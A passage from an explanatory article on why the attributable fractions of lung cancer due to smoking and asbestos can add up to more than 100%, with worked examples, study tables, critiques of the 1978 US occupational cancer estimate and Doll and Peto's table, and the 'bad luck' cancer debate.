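The fractions of 90.4% and 79.6% can also leave out deaths that an exposure brought forward, as with the radiation and the leukaemias. They compare death rates rather than numbers of deaths, and Greenland and Robins warn that the two can give different answers when an outcome is common. In one of their examples, an exposure halves everyone's remaining life and doubles the death rate. The formula gives 50%, even though the exposure shortened every life. If we count only the deaths among exposed people that happen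 within the average survival time of unexposed people, just 27% are deaths that would not have happened by then without the exposure.

Lung cancer was rare enough among the insulators that this makes little difference. At a constant rate of 602 deaths per 100,000 man-years, about 6% of the men would die of lung cancer in ten years if nothing else killed them first. Counting deaths over those ten years instead of comparing rates changes the two shares only slightly, to 90.1% and 79.1%.

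It is harder to tell how many deaths an exposure merely hastened. The 112 deaths under "smoking alone" would have happened without asbestos, but asbestos may have brought some of them forward. Klebe and colleagues argue from the biology that when a person has had both exposures, both must have played some part in the cancer. If they are right, and if playing a part means that the cancer came at least a little earlier, then smoking and asbestos each contributed to all of the deaths, and the shares would add up to 200%. We can't confirm this from the death rates, because they would look the same whether asbestos had hastened those 112 deaths slightly or not at all.

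## Do later studies and whole populations show the same thing?

The sum of 170% comes from deaths among insulators up to the end of 1976. Repeating the calculation for another group requires only the rate ratios for asbestos alone, smoking alone and both together.

### The insulators from 1981 to 2008

Markowitz, Levin and colleagues (2013), in *Asbestos, asbestosis, smoking, and lung cancer*, studied the North American insulators again. They used chest X-rays, breathing tests, and work and smoking histories collected from 2,377 of the men in the early 1980s, and traced deaths up to 2008. By then, 339 of the men had died of lung cancer. They compared the insulators with 54,243 male blue-collar workers who had not been exposed to asbestos.

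Smoking alone multiplied the lung cancer death rate by 10.3. Among insulators whose X-rays showed no asbestosis, the multiplier was 3.6 for non-smokers and 14.4 for smokers. These figures imply that 75% of the smokers' lung cancer deaths were due to smoking and 28% to asbestos, a sum of 103%. Among insulators with asbestosis, the multiplier was 7.4 for non-smokers and 36.8 for smokers, so the shares were 80% for smoking and 72% for asbestos, a sum of 152%.

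The ASCO Post's *Asbestos Exposure, Asbestosis, and Smoking Combined Greatly Increase Lung Cancer Risk*, a news report on the same study, gives ratios for all the insulators together: 5.2 for non-smokers and a little over 28 for smokers. The shares are then 81% and 63%, which add up to about 145%. The 5.2 happens to match the ratio in the 1979 table. The sum is lower than in that table mainly because the ratio for insulators who smoked is 28 instead of 53.

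The researchers recorded smoking only once, so men who quit later still counted as smokers, which would lower the ratio. But smokers in the comparison group could also quit, and their ratio hardly changed (from 10.9 in the earlier study to 10.3 in this one), so quitting probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

In the same study, according to The ASCO Post, there were 177 lung cancer deaths per 10,000 among insulators who still smoked and 90 per 10,000 among those who had quit within the past ten years. The rate was about half as high among recent quitters, a smaller reduction than the 81% that would have come from never smoking. Insulators who had quit more than 30 years earlier had about the same rate as those who had never smoked.

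### Other groups

*Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a 2015 review by Yuwadee Ngamwong and colleagues, pooled seven cohort studies and, separately, ten case-control studies. Case-control studies give odds ratios, which are close to rate ratios when the disease is rare.

Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes*, combined the individual records of 16,901 people with lung cancer and 20,965 without it, from 14 case-control studies in Europe and Canada. They estimated each person's asbestos exposure from their job history and a large collection of workplace dust measurements.

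*Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (El Zoghbi, Salameh and colleagues, 2017) lists the results of 15 studies. One followed British asbestos workers and compared those exposed for 30 years or more with those exposed for less than ten. The ratio of about 18 for smoking alone can be calculated from the interaction measures the paper reports for this study.

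The shares and sums in the table are arithmetic on the published ratios, rounded only at the end.

| Group | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Due to smoking | Due to asbestos | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulators to 1976 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 90% | 80% | 170% |
| Insulators 1981–2008, with asbestosis | 7.4 | 10.3 | 36.8 | 80% | 72% | 152% |
| Insulators 1981–2008, all | 5.2 | 10.3 | 28 | 81% | 63% | 145% |
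| British asbestos workers | 1.6 | 18 | 26.2 | 94% | 30% | 124% |
| Ten pooled case-control studies | 1.70 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 80% | 35% | 116% |
| European and Canadian men | 1.23 | 8.00 | 10.1 | 88% | 21% | 109% |
| Insulators 1981–2008, without asbestosis | 3.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 75% | 28% | 103% |
| Seven pooled cohort studies | 2.72 | 6.42 | 8.90 | 69% | 28% | 97% |
| European and Canadian women | 1.06 | 4.26 | 4.9 | 78% | 13% | 92% |

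None of the later sums reaches 170%, and the closest ones come from the same trade. The figures of 90% and 80% therefore describe one heavily exposed group over one period and shouldn't be applied to asbestos workers in general. The share due to smoking is fairly stable, between 69% and 94%. The share due to asbestos ranges from 13% to 80% and accounts for most of the variation in the sums.

Several of the sums are too close to 100% to tell whether they are above or below it. For insulators without asbestosis, the joint ratio of 14.4 has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 10.7 to 19.4. Varying only this ratio across that interval moves the sum from 70% to 128%. For the pooled cohorts, the published interval for the strength of the interaction gives sums from about 88% to 110%.

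The sum for insulators with asbestosis is much more certain. The interval for their joint ratio gives sums from 141% to 161%. For the ten pooled case-control studies, the interval for the interaction gives sums from 105% to 130%. But those studies' estimates of the effect of smoking differed by far more than chance would explain, so their average may not describe any actual group of people.

### Do the effects add or multiply?

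Epidemiologists have argued about the joint effect for decades. In 2001, Lee favoured the multiplicative pattern in *Relation between exposure to asbestos and smoking jointly and the risk of lung cancer*, while Liddell argued against it in *The interaction of asbestos and smoking in lung cancer*.

In statistics, "no multiplicative interaction" means that the joint ratio does not differ detectably from the product of the two separate ratios, so the multiplicative pattern fits. The title of El Zoghbi and colleagues' paper has this meaning, though it is easy to misread as saying that the effects do not multiply. Fourteen of their 15 studies included a test for departure from the product, and in 13 of those the researchers found no clear departure. The exception was a Swedish study, in which the ratio for asbestos was only about a third as large among smokers as among non-smokers.

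This explains why Klebe and colleagues cite the study of British asbestos workers as confirming a multiplicative interaction, while El Zoghbi and colleagues list it as having no interaction. Both describe the same result, a joint ratio about 0.9 times the product of the separate ratios.

A good fit of this kind can be weak evidence, because so few non-smokers die of lung cancer. Of the 1,878 deaths in the British study, only 32 were from lung cancer in men who had never smoked, and the confidence interval around the 0.9 runs from 0.3 to 2.4. At an asbestos factory in East London, heavier exposure multiplied the risk by 7.3 for non-smokers and 2.4 for smokers, but chance could account for even that difference. At Wittenoom, an asbestos mine in Western Australia, the data fit almost any pattern, because the ratio for non-smokers could be anywhere from about an eighth of the ratio for smokers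 to 20 times as large.

The evidence against a purely additive pattern is stronger. *Synergy between asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risks* (Erren, Jacobsen and Piekarski, 1999) examined 12 studies, and in every one the joint effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. On average it was 1.64 times as large (interval 1.33 to 2.03). The paper estimated that a third of the lung cancers among smokers exposed to asbestos were due to the interaction, compared with 72% among the insulators in the 1979 analysis. If a third is right, the shares due to smoking and asbestos can add up to at most 133%, because the two causes together cannot account for more than 100% of the cancers.

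Olsson and colleagues also found a more than additive effect in men, and no departure from the multiplicative pattern. The interaction appears weaker in the pooled cohorts, where Ngamwong and colleagues estimated that the joint effect was only 1.11 times the sum of the separate effects, and that the joint ratio was about half the product of the separate ratios (0.51, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.85). The later results for all the insulators are similar. The ratio for those who smoked was 28, which is about twice the 14.5 expected under an additive pattern and half the roughly 54 expected under a multiplicative one.

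The joint effect is probably more than additive in most groups, but it seems to be less than multiplicative in some of the heavily exposed ones. Klebe and colleagues, however, think the multiplicative pattern fits the evidence best, and they note that the 2013 insulator study has been criticized. *The role of pathologists in the diagnosis of occupational lung diseases*, a recent expert opinion from a European working group, also calls the effect multiplicative and gives an eightyfold increase for the two exposures combined, higher than any ratio in the table.

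### Why the results differ

Differences in asbestos dose alone could produce much of the spread. Dose is often measured in fibre-years, and one fibre-year is a working year of breathing air with one fibre per millilitre. Among the men in the European and Canadian studies who had any exposure, the median was 1.21 fibre-years, and only 90 of nearly 30,000 men had 15 or more. At the insulators' estimated average of 4 to 12 fibres per millilitre, a man would reach 15 fibre-years in less than four years.

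Suppose smoking multiplies the lung cancer rate by 10.9, and the effects of smoking and asbestos multiply together. If asbestos multiplies the rate by 5.2, the shares add up to 172%. If asbestos multiplies it by only 1.24, the average Olsson and colleagues found for exposed men, the shares add up to 110%. The sum can therefore fall a long way even if the two exposures always combine in the same way.

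Asbestosis also partly reflects dose, since it mostly follows heavy exposure. That could explain why the joint effect looked additive in insulators without asbestosis and much more than additive in those with it, although the scarring itself may also raise the risk. X-rays don't separate the two groups perfectly, and Klebe and colleagues point out that 1.3% of the men without signs of asbestosis at the start later died of it.

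Smoking complicates the sorting further because it makes the small shadows that doctors look for on X-rays more common. *Cigarette smoking decreases macrophage-dependent clearance to impact the biological effects* cites a US Navy programme that monitored people who had worked with asbestos. Definite abnormalities appeared in 3.1% of 32,233 smokers and 1.1% of 13,414 non-smokers. A smoker may be placed in the asbestosis group after breathing less asbestos than a non-smoker in the same group. Comparing the two would then make the share due to smoking look too small. This problem does not affect the sum of 145% for all the insulators, which does not depend on the X-rays.

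The type of fibre might also matter, but the evidence is unclear. In the three pooled cohorts exposed to chrysotile (white asbestos, the type most used today), the ratios were 2.58 for asbestos, 3.58 for smoking and 5.04 for both, so the shares add up to 78%. In three cohorts with no recorded fibre type, they add up to 101%. The share due to asbestos is about 30% in both sets, so the difference comes from smoking, which had a weaker effect in the chrysotile cohorts, perhaps because those workers smoked less.

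Even workers exposed to the same type of fibre can have very different risks. Klebe and colleagues describe an unexplained 30- to 50-fold difference in lung cancer risk between textile workers in Charleston, who used Canadian chrysotile almost exclusively, and the miners and millers who produced chrysotile in Quebec.

*Mortality from Pleural and Lung Cancer in Railway Maintenance Workers* covers people who worked mainly with crocidolite (blue asbestos) between 1960 and 1979. They had far more mesothelioma than expected, so their exposure was clearly harmful. But their lung cancer deaths did not differ significantly from the number expected from their smoking, although this does not rule out an excess. If asbestos added few or no lung cancers, its share in this group would be small, and the shares due to smoking and asbestos would probably add up to less than 100%.

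Small numbers of non-smokers make the estimates vary more. In one group of Chinese asbestos workers, the ratio for asbestos alone was 7.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 63.

Finally, researchers have defined non-smokers in different ways. In one of the case-control studies that Ngamwong and colleagues pooled, the "non-smokers" included people who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day. In the 1979 data, if a fifth of the men in each non-smoking group had really been smokers, the rate would have appeared to be 33 instead of 11 with neither exposure, and 167 instead of 58 with asbestos only. The shares would then have added up to 152% instead of 170%, with no change in anyone's actual risk.

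### From asbestos workers to everyone

All of these sums describe people with both exposures. In a whole population, most people have only one exposure or neither.

Imagine a population with the 1979 insulators' rates, in which half the people smoke and 5% work with asbestos. Suppose also that smoking is equally common among asbestos workers and everyone else. Then 47.5% of people have neither exposure, 2.5% have asbestos only, 47.5% have smoking only and 2.5% have both. The overall death rate per 100,000 person-years is:

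0.475 × 11 + 0.025 × 58 + 0.475 × 123 + 0.025 × 602 = 80.2

If nobody smoked, the rate would be 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 58 = 13.4, so smoking accounts for 83% of the deaths. If nobody worked with asbestos, the rate would be 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 123 = 67, so asbestos accounts for 16%. The two shares add up to just under 100%. The same calculation with other proportions of asbestos workers gives the following results.

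| Proportion working with asbestos | Due to smoking | Due to asbestos | Sum | Prevented by removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 4% | 87% | 84% |
| 5% | 83% | 16% | 99.8% | 86% |
| 10% | 83% | 28% | 111% | 88% |
| 20% | 83% | 44% | 127% | 91% |

As more people are exposed to asbestos, the share of lung cancer deaths due to asbestos rises steeply. The share due to smoking hardly changes, because smoking accounts for about 90% of smokers' lung cancer deaths whether or not they work with asbestos.

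The two shares still overlap, even though they add up to 99.8%. With 5% of people working with asbestos, the interaction produces 0.025 × 432 = 10.8 deaths per 100,000 person-years, and both shares include them. The sum is close to 100% because counting these deaths twice nearly offsets leaving out the 11 background deaths, which neither share includes.

With these rates, the sum passes 100% once more than about 2.5% of the population has both exposures (11/432), no matter how the exposures are otherwise distributed. In practice, the two often occur together, because blue-collar workers smoke more than white-collar workers. Suppose 5% of people work with asbestos and half the population smokes, as before, but 70% of asbestos workers smoke. Smoking then accounts for 84% of the deaths and asbestos for 21%, and the sum rises to 105%.

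### Estimates for real populations

It would be unusual for 5% of a country's people to breathe as much asbestos as the insulators did, so the real share of lung cancers due to asbestos tends to be lower. *The role of pathologists in the diagnosis of occupational lung diseases* puts it at around 4%. For smoking, Olsson and colleagues cite an older estimate for the United Kingdom of 85% in men and 47% in women. The World Health Organization has estimated that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground, causes 3% to 14% of lung cancers, depending on the country.

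For British men, the shares due to smoking and asbestos would add up to 89%, and adding radon would bring the total to between 92% and 103%. But these totals combine figures from different places, years and methods, so they are only a rough guide.

The European and Canadian records allow a better comparison, because both shares can come from the same people. Miettinen's formula calculates each exposure's share from the proportion of cases exposed and how much the exposure multiplied the risk. About 96% of the men with lung cancer had smoked, and smoking multiplied the risk by about eight, so smoking accounts for 84% of their cancers. About 51% had worked with asbestos at some time, which multiplied the risk by 1.24, so asbestos accounts for 10%. Among women, smoking accounts for 56% and asbestos for less than 2%, though the asbestos share could easily be zero.

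The estimate that asbestos accounts for 10% of men's lung cancers may be too high. When Olsson and colleagues compared only blue-collar workers, the ratios for asbestos dropped by about 10% to 15%. Lowering the ratio of 1.24 by a tenth would cut asbestos's share to about 5%, close to the pathologists' 4%. Blue-collar workers may have a higher risk than office workers for reasons other than asbestos, and if so, the lower figure is more accurate.

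Even with the higher figure, the two shares for men add up to only 94%. If the effects multiply, as they appear to in these data, about 14% of the men's cancers would still have occurred without smoking or asbestos, which is more than the 6% left after subtracting the two shares from 100%.

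## What went wrong when cancer researchers treated the shares as slices of one whole?

In the late 1970s, American scientists and officials disagreed about how much cancer work caused. Some of the low estimates came from treating the causes of cancer as slices of one whole, so a large slice for smoking left only a small one for work. A 1978 government paper explained this mistake, but its own estimate of work-related cancer was far too high for other reasons.

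### The residual argument

In a 1977 editorial, Ernst Wynder and Gio Gori divided cancer in the United States among diet, tobacco, radiation, occupation, alcohol and hormones from outside the body. Their chart attributed about 4% of cancers in men and 2% in women to occupation. They called the available figures educated estimates, and some came from private communications with other scientists. Wynder and Gori also assigned every cancer to a single cause, according to *Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States* (Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues, 1978), so a lung cancer counted under tobacco could not also be counted under occupation.

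Philip Cole, another epidemiologist, estimated in the same year that work caused less than 15% of cancer in men and less than 5% in women. He set aside cancers of the lung, breast, colon and a few other organs, which together made up about half of cancer deaths, because he thought work had little or nothing to do with them. For lung cancer, his reason was that smoking caused 90% of it. Among the remaining cancers, even bladder cancer, which was known to be related to work, was directly due to people's jobs only about 25% of the time. A quarter of the remaining half is 12.5%, and Cole settled on 15% as a reasonable figure for men.

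Cole's treatment of lung cancer is an example of the residual argument, which uses one cause's share to limit the share of all the others:

1. Smoking accounts for 90% of lung cancers.
2. A lung cancer that is due to smoking is not also due to something else.
3. Therefore everything else, including work, accounts for at most 10% of lung cancers.

The argument is valid and its first premise may well be true, but its second premise is false. We can't tell from the 90% figure what else the cases due to smoking needed. Among the insulators who smoked, smoking accounted for 90.4% of lung cancer deaths, so by the residual argument asbestos could account for at most 9.6%, but it actually accounted for 79.6%.

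The residual argument also fails for whole populations. In the imagined population where a fifth of people worked with asbestos, smoking accounted for 83% of lung cancer deaths and asbestos for 44%, but by that argument asbestos could have accounted for at most the remaining 17%.

A weaker conclusion does follow from the first premise. If 90% of lung cancers would disappear without smoking, then in a world where nobody had smoked, making workplaces safer could prevent at most the other 10%. That limit could help someone planning for such a world, but it doesn't apply while people still smoke.

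Cole's figures could still be roughly right even though this part of his reasoning was wrong. In the European and Canadian studies, asbestos accounted for perhaps 5% to 10% of men's lung cancers. The share was small because most of the men had breathed little or no asbestos, not because smoking accounted for a large share.

Levine describes similar reasoning about breast cancer. The major known risk factors account for about 25% of cases, and some people have inferred that science does not yet understand the other 75%. But the 25% of cases also needed other component causes, many of them unknown. An undiscovered cause could contribute to every case, including those already attributed to the known risk factors.

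### The government paper of 1978

Bridbord and colleagues worked at three US government bodies: the National Cancer Institute and two other federal institutes, one for environmental health and one for safety and health at work. The directors of the cancer and environmental health institutes were among the contributors. The paper, dated 15 September 1978, rejected the older estimates partly because they relied on what it called the "one-cause one-effect fallacy".

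One of its examples was mouth cancer in someone who both smokes and drinks. Bridbord and colleagues wrote that alcohol seemed to be a minor cause of cancer by itself, but that people who combined it with cigarettes had 15 times the risk of people who did neither. They asked whether such a case should be blamed on the smoking or the drinking. They added that if anyone could work out the correct percentages for all of Wynder and Gori's categories, the total would be "considerably higher than 100".

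They also cited the interaction between smoking and asbestos, one of the best studied. They wrote that most lung cancers due to asbestos were probably also due to smoking. A researcher who thought smoking fully explained the rise in lung cancer would therefore be unlikely to look for another cause, and could overlook many deaths from asbestos.

The same mistake appeared in arguments about trends. Some people argued that work could not be an important cause of cancer because cancer rates, excluding smoking-related cancers, were steady or falling slightly. Bridbord and colleagues called this subtraction sophistry because it removed the cancers in which the effects of work were best known. They were right, because subtracting a lung cancer that asbestos and smoking caused together also removes it from the evidence about asbestos.

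This shows that a large share for smoking doesn't rule out a large share for work, but it doesn't show how large the share for work is. To replace the older estimates, Bridbord and colleagues needed to know how many workers had been exposed to each hazard, how heavily, and with what effect.

### How the paper reached 20%

The researchers began with asbestos. Between 8 and 11 million American workers had been exposed to it since the start of the Second World War, about 4 million of them heavily. In studies of heavily exposed workers, including Selikoff's, 20% to 25% of deaths were from lung cancer, 7% to 10% from mesothelioma and 8% to 9% from cancers of the digestive tract, a total of 35% to 44%. From these figures, the researchers took about 40% as the risk of dying from these cancers for all 4 million heavily exposed workers, and assumed that the other exposed workers had a quarter of that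 risk.

| | Heavily exposed | Less heavily exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 4 million | 4 to 7 million |
| Share expected to die of these cancers | 40% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 1.6 million | 0.4 to 0.7 million |

The total is 2.0 to 2.3 million deaths. Spread over 30 to 35 years, that is 58,000 to 75,000 a year, or 13% to 18% of all the United States cancer deaths projected in the paper.

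For five other hazards (arsenic, benzene, chromium, nickel and petroleum products), the paper used a simpler formula:

extra cancers per year = (R − 1) × N × I

Here R is the rate ratio from a study of exposed workers, N is the number of workers exposed at the time, and I is the rate of the cancer among American men over 20. For arsenic, R was 4.7, N was 1.5 million and I was 131 per 100,000, which gives about 7,300 extra cancers a year. The total for the five hazards was 33,000.

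The formula gave only 13,900 a year for asbestos, about a quarter or a fifth of the earlier figure. The paper explained the gap mainly by turnover. The formula counted only people exposed in the early 1970s, and many more had been exposed earlier and had since left their jobs. Bridbord and colleagues suggested that the figures for the other five hazards might be too low for the same reason.

The figure of 33,000 would be about 7% or 8% of the expected cancer deaths, and multiplying it by four or five would give roughly 30% to 40%. The paper estimated at least 10% to 20%, in addition to the 13% to 18% for asbestos. It concluded that work might account for 20% or more of cancer deaths in the coming decades, and said that national cancer statistics were consistent with a share as high as 20% to 40%.

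The higher numbers got more attention. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, publicized the paper in a speech to a trade union conference that September, according to *Politicians Make Bad Scientists*, a hostile essay Havender published in 1981. The figure that became famous was 38%, the sum of the two upper limits, 18% and 20%.

### Why the estimate was too high

The biggest mistake was to apply the risks of heavily exposed insulators to millions of people who had breathed much less asbestos. Hilaski and Wang (1982), in *How valid are estimates of occupational illness?*, reconstructed the calculation for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They objected that the insulators did not represent workers in other industries, who might differ in age, sex, smoking, and how much asbestos they had breathed and for how long. They found no better support for the assumption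 that everyone else had a quarter of the risk.

Many of the exposed workers had been in shipyards, which employed 4.5 million people during the 1940s. Some probably left when the war ended, whereas the insulators in Selikoff's studies had often spent decades in the trade.

The calculation for arsenic had the same problem. The ratio of 4.7 came from smelter workers exposed for at least 15 years and followed for another 25. Among all the smelter workers in that study, the ratio was about 3, which would have given fewer than 4,000 extra cancers a year instead of 7,300. Even the lower ratio came from people who worked in a smelter, while the 1.5 million people in the calculation included anyone with some exposure to arsenic at work.

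Doll and Peto's *The causes of cancer* (1981) made the same objection much more harshly. In passages Havender quotes, they say that ignoring the dose and duration of exposure made the risk estimates "more than ten times too large" and that the method could fairly be called a confidence trick. They compare the method to assuming that a non-smoker whose colleagues smoke has a 20% risk of lung cancer because 20% of heavy smokers get it.

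The asbestos estimate also included deaths that would have happened anyway. The paper stated that about 350,000 of the 4 million heavily exposed workers would have died of the same kinds of cancer without asbestos, but it did not subtract these deaths from its total of 1.6 million for that group. Subtracting them leaves 1.25 million. If the other workers had a quarter of this smaller excess risk, the total for all workers would be about 1.6 to 1.8 million instead of 2.0 to 2.3 million. This correction alone lowers asbestos's share of cancer deaths from 13–18% to roughly 10–14%.

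Multiplying by four or five was also poorly justified. Hilaski and Wang pointed out that the estimates for the other five hazards were independent of the one for asbestos and depended heavily on the ratio chosen for each. The two asbestos figures might also have differed because the larger one was too high.

Finally, Bridbord and colleagues added shares that could overlap, despite their own warning. Most of the extra cancers from the five other hazards were in the lungs or airways, where asbestos also causes cancer. Someone exposed to both asbestos and chromium could develop a lung cancer that would not have occurred without both, and it would count twice in the total for work. The paper had no data on how often this happened, so nobody can say how much the double counting mattered, but it was probably a much smaller problem than the doses.

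Later deaths from mesothelioma provide a fairly direct check on the forecast, because smoking does not cause the disease. If 7% to 10% of the 4 million heavily exposed workers had died of it over 30 to 35 years, it would have killed between 8,000 and 13,000 of them a year. American death certificates recorded about 45,000 mesothelioma deaths from 1999 to 2015, or roughly 2,700 a year. Certificates miss some cases, but they would have to miss about two thirds for the true number to reach even 8,000. They also include deaths among people who were less heavily exposed, which the forecast leaves out.

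### Good and bad objections

Some critics attacked the estimate with the same residual argument that the paper had exposed as flawed. According to Rothman and Greenland, these critics listed the percentages of cancer due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and then said that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that two causes cannot both contribute to the same case. The critics were right that 40% was too high, but their argument would have ruled out that figure even if it had been correct.

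Hilaski and Wang came close to making the same mistake. They calculated that, if the paper's figures were right, asbestos would account for 85% of lung cancer deaths among the 1.6 million workers then exposed to it, which they found astounding given all the other causes of cancer. But the other causes are no reason to doubt that share, because a rate ratio of 6.6 gives an attributable fraction of about 85% however many of the exposed people smoke. Even among the insulators who smoked, asbestos's share was 80%. The 85% was implausible because most of the 1.6 million had probably breathed far less asbestos than the insulators.

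The paper never went through scientific peer review. Havender says its contributors filed it in the record of a government hearing without submitting it to a journal, and that at least seven of them later disavowed its claims. He was attacking government science in general, so his account deserves some caution, but other sources also show that the criticism was widespread. In UK Parliament's *Occupationally related cancers*, a minister says that scientists in both countries had severely criticized the method, and that the Health and Safety Executive did not think anyone could reliably estimate the share of cancer deaths due to work.

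*Burden of cancer at work* (2008) reports that Doll and Peto attributed 4% of American cancer deaths to occupation, with a range of 2% to 8%. Some later researchers have considered this too low. But even the National Cancer Institute, one of the three bodies behind the 1978 paper, now says in *Sir Richard Peto, F.R.S* that Doll and Peto's findings on the avoidable causes of cancer are largely still true.

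### Doll and Peto's own table

Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, criticizes Doll and Peto for a mistake that they had themselves warned against. They wrote that when causes interact, it is inappropriate to present "a neat balance sheet adding up to 100%". They said they would ignore this problem in the rest of the work, and hoped that nobody would "fall into the trap" of adding shares that overlap. Then they printed these estimates of the proportion of cancer deaths due to each factor:

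| Factor | Best estimate | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 30% | 25% to 40% |
| Alcohol | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| Diet | 35% | 10% to 70% |
| Food additives | under 1% | −5% to 2% |
| Reproductive and sexual behaviour | 7% | 1% to 13% |
| Occupation | 4% | 2% to 8% |
| Pollution | 2% | under 1% to 5% |
| Industrial products | under 1% | under 1% to 2% |
| Medicines and medical procedures | 1% | 0.5% to 3% |
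| Geophysical factors, such as sunlight | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| Infection | perhaps 10% | 1% to unknown |
| Unknown | ? | ? |

The negative figure for food additives allows for the possibility that they prevent more cancer than they cause. The best estimates add up to 97% if we count each "under 1%" as 1%. Doll and Peto did not print a total, but the sum is so close to 100% that a reader could easily take the table for a complete division of cancer among its causes. Krieger says that scientific articles and the popular press have often read it this way.

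The evidence didn't require a total near 100%. For the ten factors from tobacco to geophysical factors, the upper limits of the ranges add up to 151%, not counting infection or unknown causes.

Doll and Peto justified ignoring the overlap by saying that each separate method could prevent only a small proportion of cancer deaths. This is reasonable for the small shares, since occupation's 4% can overlap with tobacco's 30% by at most four percentage points. But tobacco's 30% and diet's 35% could overlap by as much as 30 points, so together they might account for anything from 35% to 65% of cancer deaths. The 97% therefore does not mean that only 3% of cancer deaths remain to be explained.

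Peto published nearly the same table in 1985 and added a row giving the total as "200 or more". He explained in a note that one cancer may have two or more causes and that the listed figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence. This seems believable, since someone dividing up exactly 100% would hardly have given diet a range of 10% to 70%. But the correction came four years late, and Krieger still found people citing the original table as though it divided up the whole.

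### Is two thirds of cancer bad luck?

In January 2015, Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein published an article in *Science* that made headlines because it seemed to show that two thirds of cancer was due to chance. They wanted to know why some tissues get cancer far more often than others. Every time a cell divides, it can make random errors in copying its DNA. Tomasetti and Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer and found that cancer was more likely in tissues whose stem cells divided more times over a lifetime.

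The correlation between the number of cell divisions in a tissue and its cancer risk was 0.81. Squaring it gives about 0.65, so cell divisions statistically "explained" about 65% of the variation in risk between tissues. Tomasetti and Vogelstein concluded that most of the variation was due to "bad luck" and only a third to the environment or inherited genes.

The 65% is explained variation, not an attributable fraction. It measures how closely differences in risk between tissues follow differences in cell division. A cause that raises the risk in every tissue by the same factor can produce many cancers without changing the 65%.

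Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin showed this with a thought experiment, which Krieger quotes. Suppose somebody exposes the whole US population to a new carcinogen that doubles the incidence of all 31 cancers. Half of all cases are now due to the carcinogen, but a cancer that was ten times as common as another still is. On the logarithmic scale that Tomasetti and Vogelstein used, every point moves up by the same distance, log 2, so the correlation stays at 0.81 and cell division still "explains" two thirds of the variation.

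The same would happen if a vaccine prevented half of all cancers. The 65% therefore cannot tell us how many cancers are preventable.

The inference would have failed even if the 65% had been an attributable fraction. If two thirds of cancers would not have occurred without a random copying error, many of them might also have needed tobacco smoke or an inherited mutation. Weinberg and Zaykin point out that chance, genes and the environment typically act together, so a large share for one does not rule out large shares for the others.

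Weinberg and Zaykin's clearest example is the intellectual disability caused by phenylketonuria, which, like the yellow shanks in fowl, is 100% due to genes and 100% due to diet. They add that 100% of prostate cancer is due to a chance event, the inheritance of a Y chromosome, but that this is no reason to stop looking for causes people could act on.

Rothman and Greenland extend this to all disease. A widely publicized claim from 1960 was that as much as 90% of cancer is due to environmental factors. They argue that if "environment" means everything except genes, the right figure is 100%, because every case needs some environmental conditions. They would also say that every case has some genetic cause. Even death by lightning can depend partly on inherited traits, such as athletic ability, that make someone more likely to be outdoors in a storm. These shares are defensible but not very informative,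 because the categories are so broad. Knowing how many cases a specific change would prevent is more useful.

### Causes that everyone shares

A cause can be responsible for many cases of a disease and explain almost none of the variation in who gets it if nearly everyone is exposed. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose wrote in 1985 that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, we would conclude from studies that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would still cause most cases, but it could not explain why one person got the disease and another did not.

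The biologist Lancelot Hogben had made a similar point in 1933 with an imaginary city under siege. The food in the shops no longer contains enough vitamins, so a million children grow up stunted. A biochemist has a private supply of vitamins, and his four children grow normally. Better food would greatly increase the children's average weight, but official statisticians report that diet accounts for far less than 1% of the variation in weight and conclude that ending the siege would do little good. Diet accounts for so little of the variation only because nearly all the children have the same bad diet.

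### Why the mistake has lasted

Krieger thinks researchers keep making causes add up to 100% because of a long habit of setting nature against nurture. She traces this to Francis Galton, who in 1874 treated the two as separate and competing influences. Hogben objected to this division, and in 1933 he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher what it meant to say that heredity accounts for 90% of the variation in a trait. Would the variation fall by 10% if everyone had the same environment, or by 90% if everyone had the same genes? Fisher replied that the two statements were equivalent when the effects of heredity and environment add. Hogben was concerned with cases where the effect of one depends on the other.

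This history fits the dispute about chance and cancer quite well but explains less about the one over occupational cancer. Smoking and asbestos are both environmental causes, yet Cole assumed that a large share for one left little for the other. A simpler explanation is that people are used to percentages that divide up a whole. Governments and companies also have an interest in whether an official table lists a disease as caused by workers' habits or by their workplaces.

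Krieger's most recent example is County Health Rankings, a website that ranks American counties by health. It gives 40% of the weight to social and economic factors, 30% to health behaviours, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. Its developers chose these weights partly by looking at how much of the variation in health each group of factors explained. A later study found that the four groups together explained, on average, only 54% of the variation between counties in the same state, with a range from 2.7% in Arizona to 87.2% in Wyoming. A county could not use even the full 54% to work out how many deaths it could prevent by improving its clinics or its air.

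As an alternative, Krieger recommends estimating what would happen if one specific thing changed. She cites a study estimating that a proposed $15 minimum wage in New York City could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. The researchers did not have to decide what percentage of those deaths was also due to smoking, poor medical care or anything else.

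## Can the shares be made to add up to 100%?

Several methods produce shares that add up to 100% or to the joint attributable fraction. For the insulators who smoked, the methods all start from the same four death rates per 100,000 man-years: 11 with neither exposure, 58 with asbestos only, 123 with smoking only and 602 with both. They differ in how they treat the interaction excess, the 432 deaths that removing either exposure would have prevented.

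### Leaving the interaction separate

One option is to give the 432 deaths due to the interaction their own share instead of dividing them between smoking and asbestos. The shares are then 1.8% background, 7.8% asbestos alone, 18.6% smoking alone and 71.8% interaction, which add up to 100%.

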